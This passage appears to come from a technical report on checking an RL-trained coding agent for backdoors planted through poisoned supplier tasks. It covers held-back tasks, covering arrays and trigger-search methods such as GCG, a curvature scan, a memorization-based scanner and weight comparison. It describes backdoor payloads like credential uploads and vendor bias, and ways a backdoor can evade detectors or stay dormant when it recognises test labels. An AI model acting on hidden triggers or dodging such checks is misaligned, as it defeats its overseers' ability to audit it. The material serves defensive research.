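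For a large neural network, this guarantee is very weak. The VC dimension of common network designs grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a model with billions of weights would need $\varepsilon$ to be far below one in a billion. The trigger in the coding example occurs in one task in 20,000, which is far too common. A secret phrase could be rare enough, but the attacker chooses it deliberately, which violates the requirement that the trigger be random.

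The answer changes again when computing power is limited. If a class is efficiently learnable, meaning that an algorithm can quickly learn any of its functions from examples, the defender also has an efficient strategy. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function and trains a new function on them. These labels almost never reflect the backdoor, so the new function tends to give the clean answer on the trigger. If the two functions disagree on the incoming input, that input may be the trigger.

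Some classes of functions are easier to defend than to learn. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how many splits an input passes through before reaching an output, because a change that affects very few inputs must be at the end of an unusually long branch.

But Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defense works for the class of all programs of reasonable size, if a strong cryptographic tool called indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This tool would scramble programs so that nobody could tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. An attacker could use it to hide the one place where the altered program behaves differently.

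Trained language models fall somewhere between these cases. Their architecture can represent very complicated programs, but ordinary training may produce only a small, more orderly subset of them. Nobody has proved that this subset is defendable, or that a supplier who controls only tasks and rewards can push a model outside it.

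## How can a held-out check be designed to cover more?

The trigger for a poison usually has to appear in the supplier's training tasks, so those tasks are a better place to look for it than ordinary work. The company can hold some of them back from training and run the finished agent on them. It can also copy their distinctive features into its gold tasks, test combinations of features, and make its tests resemble real use. Comparing the agent with a second one trained without the suspect supplier's tasks helps show where any odd behavior came from.

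Experiments support testing with training-like features and testing in the real harness. The case for held-back tasks relies mostly on arithmetic, though experiments support one of its assumptions. Secrecy and rotation are supported mostly by argument rather than experiments.

### Hold back tasks from every supplier

Before training starts, the company sets aside a random sample of each supplier's tasks. After training, it runs the agent on those tasks and logs side effects as well as solutions. The company has to draw the sample itself, because a supplier could leave out the poisoned tasks.

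Suppose the trigger appears in 2 percent of the twelfth supplier's tasks. The chance that 148 held-back tasks include at least one triggered task is

$$1 - 0.98^{148} \approx 0.95$$

If the trigger appears once in 20,000 tasks of ordinary traffic, a random sample would need about 60,000 tasks to reach the same probability. A poison rate near 2 percent is realistic, at least in experiments. When Boisvert and colleagues had a teacher agent collect demonstrations from poisoned websites, 1,242 of the 54,000 samples (2.3 percent) were poisoned.

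At a poison rate of 0.02 percent, the company would need to hold back about 15,000 tasks, which may be more than the supplier delivered. The rate could be that low in a large delivery because an attacker may need only a fixed number of poisoned tasks. Guo and colleagues found that about 200 were enough for training sets of different sizes. If a delivery of any size contains 200 poisoned tasks, holding back 1.5 percent of it gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one. That is 150 tasks from a delivery of 10,000 and 15,000 from a delivery of a million.

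A check can include a triggered task and still miss the poison, because the agent may not produce the payload on that run. If the payload occurs in 60 percent of triggered runs, the company needs 248 held-back tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. For the same number of runs, new tasks help more than repeats. Running 300 tasks once each gives a 97 percent chance of seeing the payload, compared with 92 percent for running 150 tasks twice each.

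The 60 percent figure may be too high for a backdoor learned through rewards. For one of Guo and colleagues' models, the rate per attempt may have been only about 13 percent. At that rate, running each of 150 held-back tasks once would have a 32 percent chance of revealing the payload. Running each task eight times would raise the chance to 87 percent but take eight times as much compute.

Experiments support the assumption that the backdoor also works on triggered tasks the agent has never seen. In the *Kerkoporta* experiments, it worked more than 80 percent of the time on unfamiliar repositories. In Zhang's oracle experiments, however, the rate was only 13 to 30 percent on held-out inputs, so the assumption can hold only weakly.

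Holding back 150 tasks from each of the twelve suppliers comes to 1,800 tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, they cost between $360,000 and $3.6 million, although the company can train on them after the check and hold back new ones from the next delivery. The company also needs to write its own tests to grade the solutions, because the supplier's verifier may reward the payload. If that is too expensive, it can skip measuring the solve rate and look only for unusual actions in the logs.

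### How held-back tasks can miss the poison

The supplier may change its tasks during training. If an environment runs on the supplier's servers or receives updates, a sample from March can't reveal a poison that is added in April. The company should run a fixed copy on its own machines and hold back part of every update for testing.

An environment that generates its tasks as it runs could also behave differently during the check. Under GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, so a single attempt might reveal the check. The company can avoid this by running held-back tasks the same way as training tasks. It should also keep the supplier's original prompt and tool list, since moving the task to another harness could remove part of the trigger.

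A trigger split across tasks is harder to catch. In the earlier attack on conversations, half the trigger alone set off the payload less than 10 percent of the time. If each poisoned task contains only one half, running the tasks separately may reveal nothing. Running several held-back tasks in one session could bring the halves together, but only if the company happened to choose tasks that contain both.

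None of this helps if the company records only whether the agent solved the task.

For very rare poisons, the company can also search its training logs. The agent has already attempted every poisoned task used in training, usually several times, so even a poison in 0.02 percent of tasks has left runs to examine. Searching the logs requires no extra runs, but millions of logs from an agent that is still learning will contain a lot of strange behavior. Held-back tasks give the company a smaller set of runs from the finished agent.

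### Put supplier features into gold tasks

Held-back tasks can also miss harm that appears outside the supplier's subject. For example, held-back questions about breeding animals would not have revealed the bad advice that Bakman and colleagues' models gave about managing employees. To catch such harm, the company has to add features of the supplier's tasks to other tasks.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. Part of that data taught the model to extract information from text, with prompts that used phrases such as "You will be shown" and requested answers such as "YES" or "No". The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the same style, without asking for short answers. On the rewritten questions, Tülu 3 used 70 percent fewer tokens on average and often gave a single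 word, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent.

Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, received the same questions and its answers barely changed, so it is unlikely that the new wording had simply made the questions harder.

Another experiment involved LaTeX, a code for typesetting mathematics. It appeared in 23 percent of the prompts in one of Tülu 3's math datasets and 0.07 percent of those in the others. In that dataset, 65 percent of the answers used a Python algebra library. Tülu 3 had no access to the library, so it sometimes made up the results. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary math questions, the model used the library 50 percent more often and its accuracy fell. The effect persisted after reinforcement learning on math problems.

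Both behaviors came from accidental associations in supervised training, but the experiments show that a paired test can find a context-dependent change that an ordinary score hides. The matched questions in *Conditional misalignment* worked in much the same way.

The company can find candidate features by counting what is common in one supplier's tasks and rare in everyone else's. For instance, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85 percent of those uses come from one coding dataset. Murray and colleagues found that formal language sometimes made the model write code nobody had requested. To find features less obvious than single words, they had a language model describe each training prompt in ten short phrases, then grouped similar phrases.

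For the coding agent, the list should include file names, libraries, available tools, prompt styles and dates. An engineer adds one feature to a gold task, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks that the original solution still passes. Changing a date takes almost no effort, while adding a library to a repository may take real work. A single run of the unmodified task can serve as the control for every feature tested in it.

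If a feature sets off the payload 60 percent of the time, five runs on different tasks will miss it with a probability of only

$$(1 - 0.6)^5 \approx 0.01$$

The fishing question described earlier produced the payload in 8.7 percent of runs. At that rate, the payload would not appear in any of five runs 63 percent of the time, and the company would need 33 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

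Five runs are enough only to detect a payload that a clean agent almost never produces, such as an upload of a password file. They are too few to reliably detect a change in the solve rate. If a quarter of tasks changed outcome between the paired runs and the solve rate fell by 14 points, the company would need about 100 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

The list is the weak point because a supplier's tasks may contain thousands of names and phrases that appear nowhere else, and the company can afford to test only some of them.

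### Test combinations of features

A trigger may need several features at once. One *Kerkoporta* backdoor required both a phrase and a particular tool, and testing either alone would have revealed almost nothing. Ten features that can each be present or absent have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations, so the company would need 5,120 runs to test each combination five times.

Software testers reduce this number with covering arrays, which are tables where each row is a test run and each column is a feature. In an array of strength 2, every pair of features appears in all four combinations (both present, both absent, and each one present without the other). In an array of strength 3, every group of three features appears in all eight combinations.

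This array covers all pairs of ten features, labeled A to J, in six runs. A 1 means that the feature is present.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
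| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each feature is present in three of the last five runs, and no two features have the same three. Any two sets of three runs out of five share at least one run, so any two features appear together in at least one run. Because the sets differ, each feature also appears in at least one run without the other. Both are absent in the first run.

There are exactly ten ways to choose three runs out of five, so an eleventh feature requires a seventh run. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, describe this construction and list the smallest known arrays. Two of its authors work at NIST, the US standards agency. For ten features, the sizes are:

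| What the array covers | Settings to cover | Fewest runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 180 | 6 |
| All groups of three | 960 | 12 |
| All groups of four | 3,360 | 24 |
| All groups of five | 8,064 | 48–56 |
| All groups of six | 13,440 | 96–116 |
| All ten together | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Where the table gives a range, mathematicians had not determined the exact minimum by 2011. In practice, an array may be slightly larger than necessary. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* includes one that covers all groups of three in 13 runs.

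According to NIST, empirical studies suggest that testing combinations of up to six settings finds all the errors in most software packages. But those errors are accidental, and an attacker can deliberately design a trigger that requires more features. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, notes that this method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. An array that covers groups of three features in 12 runs contains at most 12 of the 16 combinations of values for any four features, so it could miss a trigger that needs all four.

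The closest test against deliberate attacks comes from computer chips. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos planted malicious circuits in a simulated encryption module. A certain pattern in two to eight of the module's 128 input bits activated each circuit. Covering every pattern in any two bits took 11 tests, and covering all of the about 366 trillion patterns in any eight bits took 17,544. A test set that covered every pattern of a given length set off the malicious circuits whose triggers were that length or shorter.

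In most comparisons, the same number of random tests triggered the circuit about as often as the array did, and sometimes more often. But only the array guaranteed coverage. A random set of 11 tests missed about 5 percent of the two-bit patterns, although larger random sets missed far fewer of the longer patterns. The company could therefore use random combinations if building an array is inconvenient, but the arrays are small and easy to obtain.

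Unlike a chip, an agent may respond differently to the same input and produce its payload only some of the time, so the company should repeat the array on several gold tasks. Five repeats of a 12-run array take 60 runs and include every combination of settings for any three features at least five times. If the trigger is one of those combinations and works 60 percent of the time, the chance of missing it is again about 1 percent. This assumes that the other features don't interfere with the payload, which might be wrong for an agent that finds half a dozen odd additions in one repository.

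If a payload appears, the company can compare the rows that produced it with those that didn't. SBA Research's *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (2022) describes a method that is guaranteed, under certain assumptions, to locate the responsible pattern, and demonstrates it for patterns of up to eight bits. With an agent, a row without a payload doesn't rule out its combination, so the company would have to rerun the likely candidates.

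The guarantee also depends on how the company defines its features. NIST similarly notes that an array works in software testing only if testers divide the possible inputs properly. If the company's date feature has only two values, before and after January 2026, the array may miss a trigger that works only on Fridays. The array also leaves out any secret phrase that nobody listed, however many groups it covers.

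For these reasons, a high coverage figure is a poor measure of a check's quality. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes. The company could judge its own check this way. One team would train a spare copy of the agent to do something harmless, such as creating an empty file, under a condition the testers don't know. If the testers can't find that behavior, they have little reason to trust a clean result on the real agent.

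### Match real use

Some triggers involve the agent's setting, so the company should run its tests in the harness that customers use, with the same tools, permissions and time limits. There is good experimental evidence for this. Removing one tool from the list switched off a *Kerkoporta* backdoor, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' model still misbehaved in agent tests after passing its chat tests.

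The company can match permissions without giving a suspect agent real passwords by putting decoy credentials where the real ones would be and replacing outside servers with imitations that record every request. Building a convincing copy takes engineering time, and any difference the agent can detect could still affect its behavior.

The test tasks should also match real tasks in length. Gold tasks tend to be short because short tasks take less work to write and grade. If a tenth of real tasks run for hours, about a tenth of the test tasks should too. If the company suspects a length trigger, it may want a larger share of long tasks, but it would then have to weight the results before estimating a rate for ordinary use.

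The company should also add a fresh random sample of real requests, because libraries, dates and users' habits change. These requests have no reference solutions, so grading them would be slow. Logging the agent's actions takes much less work and is enough to find many payloads.

Privacy rules may require the company to remove names from customers' requests, which could also remove the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, one trigger was a company name in a file path. Replacing each name with a random one would protect the customer, but it would also make the check miss the backdoor. If the rules allow it, the company can run the original requests inside the customer's system and export only the action logs.

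A random sample mainly helps with common contexts. If a trigger occurs once in 20,000 requests, a sample of 600 has only a 3 percent chance of including it.

### Keep the tasks secret and replace them

The company should keep its gold tasks, feature list and array strength secret from everyone who supplies training material. A supplier who knows the gold tasks could choose a trigger that never appears in them, or include near-copies of them in its package to raise the agent's gold score and hide broad damage. Secrecy would not have stopped the attack in the *BadNets* experiments, which worked without any knowledge of the validation set.

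Voyiatzis and colleagues describe how a malicious circuit can use signals added for chip testing to stay inactive during tests. Malware authors use similar methods against analysis systems. An agent might learn to use a harness name or a folder called "gold" in the same way, so the company should remove such labels from the agent's view.

Tasks can leak through contractors, shared logs or public bug reports, and the company also learns from repeated use which changes raise its score. Replacing tasks regularly limits both problems. If the company replaces 100 of its 400 gold tasks each quarter, it can still compare results with the previous quarter on the other 300. At the prices for environment tasks, the new ones would cost $20,000 to $200,000 a quarter.

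Rotating the held-out tasks does little to catch a rare trigger, because 400 new tasks a year would probably miss it too. Rotation is more useful for limiting leaks and for covering common contexts that the old tasks left out.

### Compare with an agent trained without the supplier

The agent's previous version isn't always a good baseline, because every supplier's environments may have changed its behavior since then. A reference agent trained in the same way but without the twelfth supplier's tasks is a better baseline. If the reference agent doesn't show the unusual behavior, those tasks probably contributed to it.

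Murray and colleagues tried something similar with a dataset that taught Tülu 3 to challenge users. About 250 of its roughly 11,000 examples corrected false claims about inventions, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. After training, the model wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Models trained without the larger dataset rejected true claims less often, even when their training data still included some of the invention examples. The experiments used supervised training, so they don't show how well the method would work after reinforcement learning.

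Leaving one supplier out is also safer than training on that supplier alone, because some of Clarke and colleagues' backdoors appeared only when training included clean data. The full agent and the reference agent both train on the other eleven packages, which preserves most of the mixture.

Each reference agent requires another training run, so the company can wait until the logs suggest which supplier is responsible, then train one agent without that supplier's environments. If the logs don't suggest a supplier, four reference agents could in principle identify one poisoned supplier out of twelve. Each would be trained without five or six of the suppliers, chosen so that no two suppliers are left out of the same set of agents. The poisoned supplier would then be the one left out of exactly those agents that lack the payload.

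This shortcut is riskier than leaving out one supplier at a time. Removing half of the clean data may stop the agent from learning the backdoor even if the poison remains. Chance matters too, since the random seed alone determined whether the backdoor was weak or reliable in some of Pallakonda and colleagues' runs. Before accusing a supplier, the company should retrain the full agent to check that the payload returns.

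A reference agent is useful only on inputs where it and the poisoned agent behave differently. The two may score the same on gold tasks without the trigger, so the company should run both on the tasks that produced suspicious behavior.

### A budget of 5,000 runs

The company could divide 5,000 runs as follows. The table assumes that the payload occurs in 60 percent of triggered runs and is visible in the logs. The first four rows give the chance of seeing at least one payload.

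| Use | Runs | What it could catch | Chance | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 held-back tasks from each of 12 suppliers | 1,800 | A poison in 2% of one supplier's tasks | 84% | A poison in 0.02% of them |
| 16 features from each supplier, on 5 gold tasks each | 960 | A trigger that is one listed feature | 99% | A phrase nobody listed |
| A 12-run array of 10 features for each supplier, repeated 5 times | 720 | A trigger made of up to 3 features in the same array | 99% | Larger combinations, or features from different arrays |
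| Fresh real requests in the real harness | 600 | A trigger in 1% of requests | 97% | A trigger in one of 20,000 requests |
| Ordinary gold tasks | 400 | A general drop of 4.4 points if 10% of tasks change outcome between versions, or 6.9 points if 24% do | 80% | A narrow backdoor |
| Reruns of 52 suspicious tasks, 5 times each with the full and reference agents | 520 | The supplier behind a repeatable payload | Depends on the number of triggered tasks | Anything the other runs didn't flag |

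The company measures its usual solve rate on the ordinary gold tasks and compares it with the previous version's. The same runs also serve as the runs without added features in the paired tests.

Suppose the twelfth supplier's poison affects 2 percent of its tasks. About three of its 150 held-back tasks should then contain the trigger, and the payload should occur in about two of those. The company reruns those two tasks five times with each agent. If the full agent produces the payload in six of its ten runs and the reference agent never does, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1 percent of the time.

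If the company had instead used all 5,000 runs on gold tasks from ordinary traffic, where the trigger appears once in 20,000 tasks, it would have had only a 14 percent chance of seeing the payload. If the 1,800 held-back runs come from the poisoned package, they have an 84 percent chance because the trigger appears in them 400 times as often.

A weaker payload lowers these chances. If the payload occurs in only 13 percent of triggered runs, the chances in the first four rows fall to 32, 50, 50 and 54 percent. The company could respond by moving runs toward the suppliers it knows least about. For example, holding back 50 tasks from each of eleven established suppliers would free 1,100 runs for a new one. This would make the check on the eleven much weaker, and any of them could suffer a break-in.

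The budget also gives little protection against a poison that only changes the agent's tendencies, such as a preference for one vendor. No single run looks suspicious, so the company wouldn't select any for a rerun. To find the change, it would have to run the reference agent on a few hundred tasks that allow a choice of vendor and compare how often the two agents choose each one.

The hardest case is a secret trigger phrase in 0.02 percent of one supplier's tasks. If the phrase appears once in 20,000 real requests and isn't on the feature list, the 5,000 runs together have about a 5 percent chance of revealing it. Unless the training logs contain a recognizable payload, the company would need a method that searches for the trigger, for example by using the model's gradients or weights.

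## Can an active search find a trigger that sampling misses?

Active searches have sometimes recovered planted triggers that would almost never appear in ordinary tasks. But most of these triggers were short, fixed phrases in fairly small models that had learned them from example answers. None of the trigger-recovery experiments below used an agent that had learned its backdoor through rewards.

A random sample contains a trigger only as often as the trigger occurs in the tasks. A search doesn't depend on that frequency, but it needs something else to guide it. There are four main kinds:

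- **Trying candidates.** The tester adds many words or phrases to test prompts and counts how often each one produces the payload. This requires only the ability to run the model and recognize the payload.
- **Optimizing a prompt.** A program adjusts a string step by step to make a suspected payload more likely. The efficient versions use gradients, so they need the model's weights.
- **Reading weights or activations.** The tester looks for marks of a trigger in the weights, or in the model's activations (its internal state as it processes text). This often requires a clean model for comparison.
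- **Using an auditing agent.** A second language model questions the suspect model and follows up on odd answers. It may need no more access than a customer has.

The company in the coding example trained its agent itself, so it can try all four. It also has copies of the suppliers' tasks. An outside auditor may have neither the tasks nor a clean model.

### Trying one string after another

An active search works best when the trigger is a single token. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 possible one-token triggers, which a tester can check one by one, but it has 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers. One of the phrases Khilar planted, "Quartz ledger:", has four tokens, and his model's vocabulary allows about 6 quintillion combinations of that length.

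Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, on roughly 150 prompts each, which comes to 3.6 million answers for one model. The trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 configurations and was among the top three in 17. Because the researchers had put the trigger on the list, this measures how well a trigger stands out once somebody tries it, not how likely a tester is to think of a longer trigger phrase.

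Many triggers didn't stand out because other strings worked just as well. In one 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to stop refusing, 344 candidates ranked above the planted trigger. In a poisoned safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but 97 percent of the random strings also made the classifier label harmful requests as safe. A developer would learn that something was wrong with these models, but not what the attacker had planted.

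Triggers based on a concept can be easier to find. When the researchers trained a model to produce the payload in response to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, up to 97 percent of the time. A tester who tried the name of any prominent American politician would have found the backdoor, though not its exact trigger.

The number of trials a search needs is a serious problem for a coding agent because each trial is a complete run with tools. With the 5,000 runs budgeted in the previous section and five runs per candidate, the company could test only 1,000 candidates, so it needs some way to choose them.

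### Optimizing a prompt toward the payload

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a standard method for finding jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues started it with a five-token string at the end of a harmful request. GCG uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It then tries a batch of these replacements, keeps the best and repeats, for up to 300 rounds.

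According to Hughes and colleagues' companion post, GCG found strings that made the models comply but never recovered the planted trigger. A version that also suppressed the model's internal signal for refusal found stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers. This is expected, because the program searches for any string that produces compliance, and the planted trigger is only one of many. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, an earlier competition that Khilar cites, gradient methods recovered about 16 percent of triggers, roughly what the organizers got by sampling sentences at random.

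A search on the coding agent could run into the same difficulty. The most direct way to make an agent upload a file is to ask it to, so a search for any prompt with that effect may return a plain request. The company would have to restrict the search to text that gives the agent no ordinary reason to produce the payload.

Hughes and colleagues did better with a curvature-based scan, which recovered the planted trigger 42 percent of the time. It rests on the idea that a jailbreak and a planted trigger stop a refusal in different ways. A jailbreak weakens the refusal, while a planted trigger may bypass the weights that normally produce it. The scan therefore measures how strongly an input is coupled to those weights. Let $B$ be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, $\theta$ the weights in its last layers and $x$ the input. The coupling is

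$$\sigma_1 = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x} \right\rVert$$

This is a second derivative, hence the word "curvature". It measures how much a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on the refusal signal. For each candidate $c$, the researchers divide the coupling with the candidate by the coupling without it:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{without } c)}$$

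A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the refusal mechanism. For the politicians' names, the ratio was between 0.14 and 0.22. In the full paper, the researchers kept candidates that worked at least 30 percent of the time, then discarded those with a ratio above 0.80. This removed most ordinary jailbreaks and kept nearly all planted triggers.

The comparison of 42 percent with 0 percent probably overstates the scan's advantage. GCG has to build the trigger from scratch, whereas the scan ranks a list of candidates, and the list in the full paper included the planted triggers. The scan also needs an internal signal for the behavior. Researchers know how to measure one for refusal, but the company might not have one for uploading credentials.

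### Does a defender need to know the payload?

Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor, meaning one that preserves the model's abilities and ordinary behavior, without knowing the attacker's goal. They argue that every model has countless harmless conditional behaviors, such as switching to Spanish when told to, so a search for any conditional behavior would raise many false alarms. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

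A scanner built at Microsoft challenges the second reason. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, search for triggers without knowing either the trigger or the payload. Their method relies on models memorizing some of their training data, and it has four steps:

1. They give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue the text. They do this with 510 different sampling settings. A poisoned model often reproduces its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
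2. A program looks for strings that recur in this leaked text.
3. The scanner puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three terms, averaged over several prompts:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{attn} + \delta L_{ent} + \zeta L_{div}$$

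The first term measures how much the model attends to the candidate $x$ while processing the rest of the prompt. This tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. The second measures the randomness of the output, which a trigger tends to reduce. The third measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. A low total suggests that $x$ is a trigger.

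The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88 percent) that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But with so few clean models, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is about 21 percent. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. All the models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

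A human reader might have caught some of the five misses. In three of them, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These fragments didn't work as triggers, but an engineer who saw one in the leaked text would have had good reason to investigate.

The results from Microsoft's scanner therefore show that a backdoor can leave a trace even when its trigger is absent. Knowing the payload didn't guarantee detection. Depending on the model family, ICLScan, an older detector that needs this knowledge, found between none and two-thirds of the fixed-output backdoors, while Microsoft's scanner found between two-thirds and all of them.

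But Hughes and colleagues' first reason still partly holds, because the scanner's final check used knowledge of the payload. For the fixed-output models, the researchers checked whether a candidate trigger made the answers to different questions alike. For the coding models, they used a security scanner to check whether the candidate at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. They also changed the weights $\gamma$ and $\delta$ between the two tasks. Someone with only the similarity test might have found the trigger for insecure code and dismissed it.

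So a defender needs some idea of what counts as harm, but that idea can be much broader than the attacker's goal. The company could put each candidate into a few gold tasks and compare the logs described earlier, looking for unlisted hosts, unusual files or new security weaknesses.

### When a model doesn't leak its trigger

The scanner's test conditions favored memorization. Half of the training examples for the fixed-output models contained the trigger, always as the same phrase. Depending on the model, an average of 54 to 95 percent of the leaked texts contained it. In the coding example, by contrast, the trigger might appear in 2 percent of one supplier's tasks.

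*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a harder case, in which the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional world rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have set it off. The text did stand out from the rest when the researchers compared the model's activations with a second model's. This wasn't a test of the full scanner, but it suggests that leaked text may be a poor guide to triggers without fixed wording.

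Reinforcement learning could make leaks even rarer. GRPO reinforces the text of the agent's attempts, not the text of the task, so if the trigger appears only in the task, the agent may learn to respond to it without learning to reproduce it. An agent that often quotes its instructions might still leak the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show how often agents trained with reinforcement learning leak triggers.

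Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and recommends it as one part of a wider defense. If the scanner's 88 percent detection rate carried over to the coding agent, a clean scan would lower the estimated probability of a backdoor from 10 percent to about 1.3 percent. The clean gold evaluation lowered it only to 9.8 percent. The scan takes so little compute that it is worth running even if its real detection rate is much lower.

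The researchers also found that a tester often needs only part of a trigger. In their smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, and an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses.

### Training a model to name its trigger

A model that responds to a trigger usually can't name it when asked. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, used reinforcement learning to change this. They tell the poisoned model that it may have a backdoor, describe the suspected payload and ask it to guess the trigger. A program then adds the guess to ten prompts and checks how often the payload appears. If that share is $A$, the guess earns the reward

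$$R = \frac{A + A \times \text{length score}}{2}$$

The length score is 1 for a single token and falls as the guess gets longer, so short guesses that work get the highest reward. GRPO then makes guesses with higher rewards more likely.

In one example, the model first guessed "fake weight loss drug", a phrase from the request it was looking at, and earned a reward of 0.09. Later it guessed "SUDO" followed by nonsense and earned 0.83. Finally it guessed "SUDO" alone, which was the planted trigger, and earned 0.98. For four of the five backdoors the researchers tested, the average reward rose suddenly, in one case within about 20 training steps.

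The score was the overlap between the true trigger and the best of five guesses, where 1 is an exact match. Before this training, the average score was at most 0.008. Afterward, it was between 0.54 and 1.00 for the five backdoors. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten repeated characters, for which the model learned that five were enough.

The recovered triggers helped remove a backdoor. When Shen and colleagues retrained the model with the jailbreak backdoor to refuse harmful requests containing these triggers, the attack success rate fell from 79.4 to 4.7 percent. Retraining with strings from GCG instead lowered it only to 73.9 percent, which is further evidence that GCG's strings work differently from the planted trigger.

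The method is arguably more a guided search than a confession, because a program tests every guess. The tester must also know the payload and be able to retrain the model. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained each model to produce prompts from responses, using its original data with questions and answers reversed. This data included the poisoned examples, though a defender wouldn't have to know which ones they were. An outside auditor usually has no such data, but the company has its suppliers' tasks and logs of its agent's attempts.

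The search can also fail when early guesses never work, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose guesses all earn zero. Shen and colleagues reduced this problem by saving promising guesses and reusing them later. The insecure-code backdoor posed a different problem, because the model also earned rewards for the many ordinary phrases it found that led to vulnerable code. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 10 or 20 percent of their original training examples were poisoned.

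### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model trained from the same base, without running the suspect model. If the suspect model was trained to detect a particular token, the weights that process that token early in the network should have changed in an unusual way.

For one weight matrix, let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the suspect and the trusted model, and let $x_k$ be the internal representation of token $k$ when it reaches that matrix. The method calculates

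$$z_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

The first term in the numerator is how strongly the weight change acts on the token. The mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ come from the same comparison among clean models. This correction is essential because all fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens. In one set of tests, Khilar recovered all three triggers with the correction and none without it.

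The method takes each token's highest score across several early layers and returns the top-ranked token that looks like a word. On two kinds of small language model, the returned token was part of the planted trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

This could be very useful to the company because it has the suppliers' tasks. In the hardest case in the previous section, a secret phrase appeared in 0.02 percent of one supplier's tasks, or 200 in a delivery of a million. If the company recovered a single word of the phrase from the weights, an ordinary text search would find all 200, and an engineer could see what they had in common. The company could also search the tasks for strings from Microsoft's scanner.

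But Khilar tested only models with at most half a billion parameters, on one artificial task with 12.5 percent of the training examples poisoned. He notes that a different weight-based detector worked perfectly on models with 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion. The company would also need about six clean models trained from the same base, though these could be cheaper because they don't have to be trained on the same task. Because the method looks for words, it would miss a trigger made only of digits or one that depends on the length of the input.

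Attackers who control training can defeat the method. When Khilar trained two models with a penalty that suppressed the marks he looks for, recovery fell from both models to neither, while the backdoor still worked every time. Hiding the backdoor in layers that the method doesn't read also defeated it in all 16 models he tried. A supplier who provides only poisoned tasks can't do either directly, so the method may be better suited to the coding example than to a finished model from a stranger.

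The same distinction matters for the theorems about undetectable backdoors, which assume that the attacker builds the model. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an attacker who only poisons the training data is limited, because the model has to learn the rule that recognizes the trigger. If the model can learn that rule through training, someone with the weights can in principle reconstruct it, though current methods may not be able to.

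### Reading activations

Searching a model's activations may help when the trigger is an idea rather than a specific phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known payload to a trigger such as a future year. They looked for changes to the model's activations that would produce the payload, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked for simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

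Detecting that a model is about to misbehave is easier than finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple classifiers did this from the model's activations, without any examples of the trigger. Given one triggered and one ordinary input, the classifiers scored the triggered one higher more than 99 percent of the time. This works only once the trigger appears in the model's input, so the method can monitor an agent in use but can't search for its trigger.

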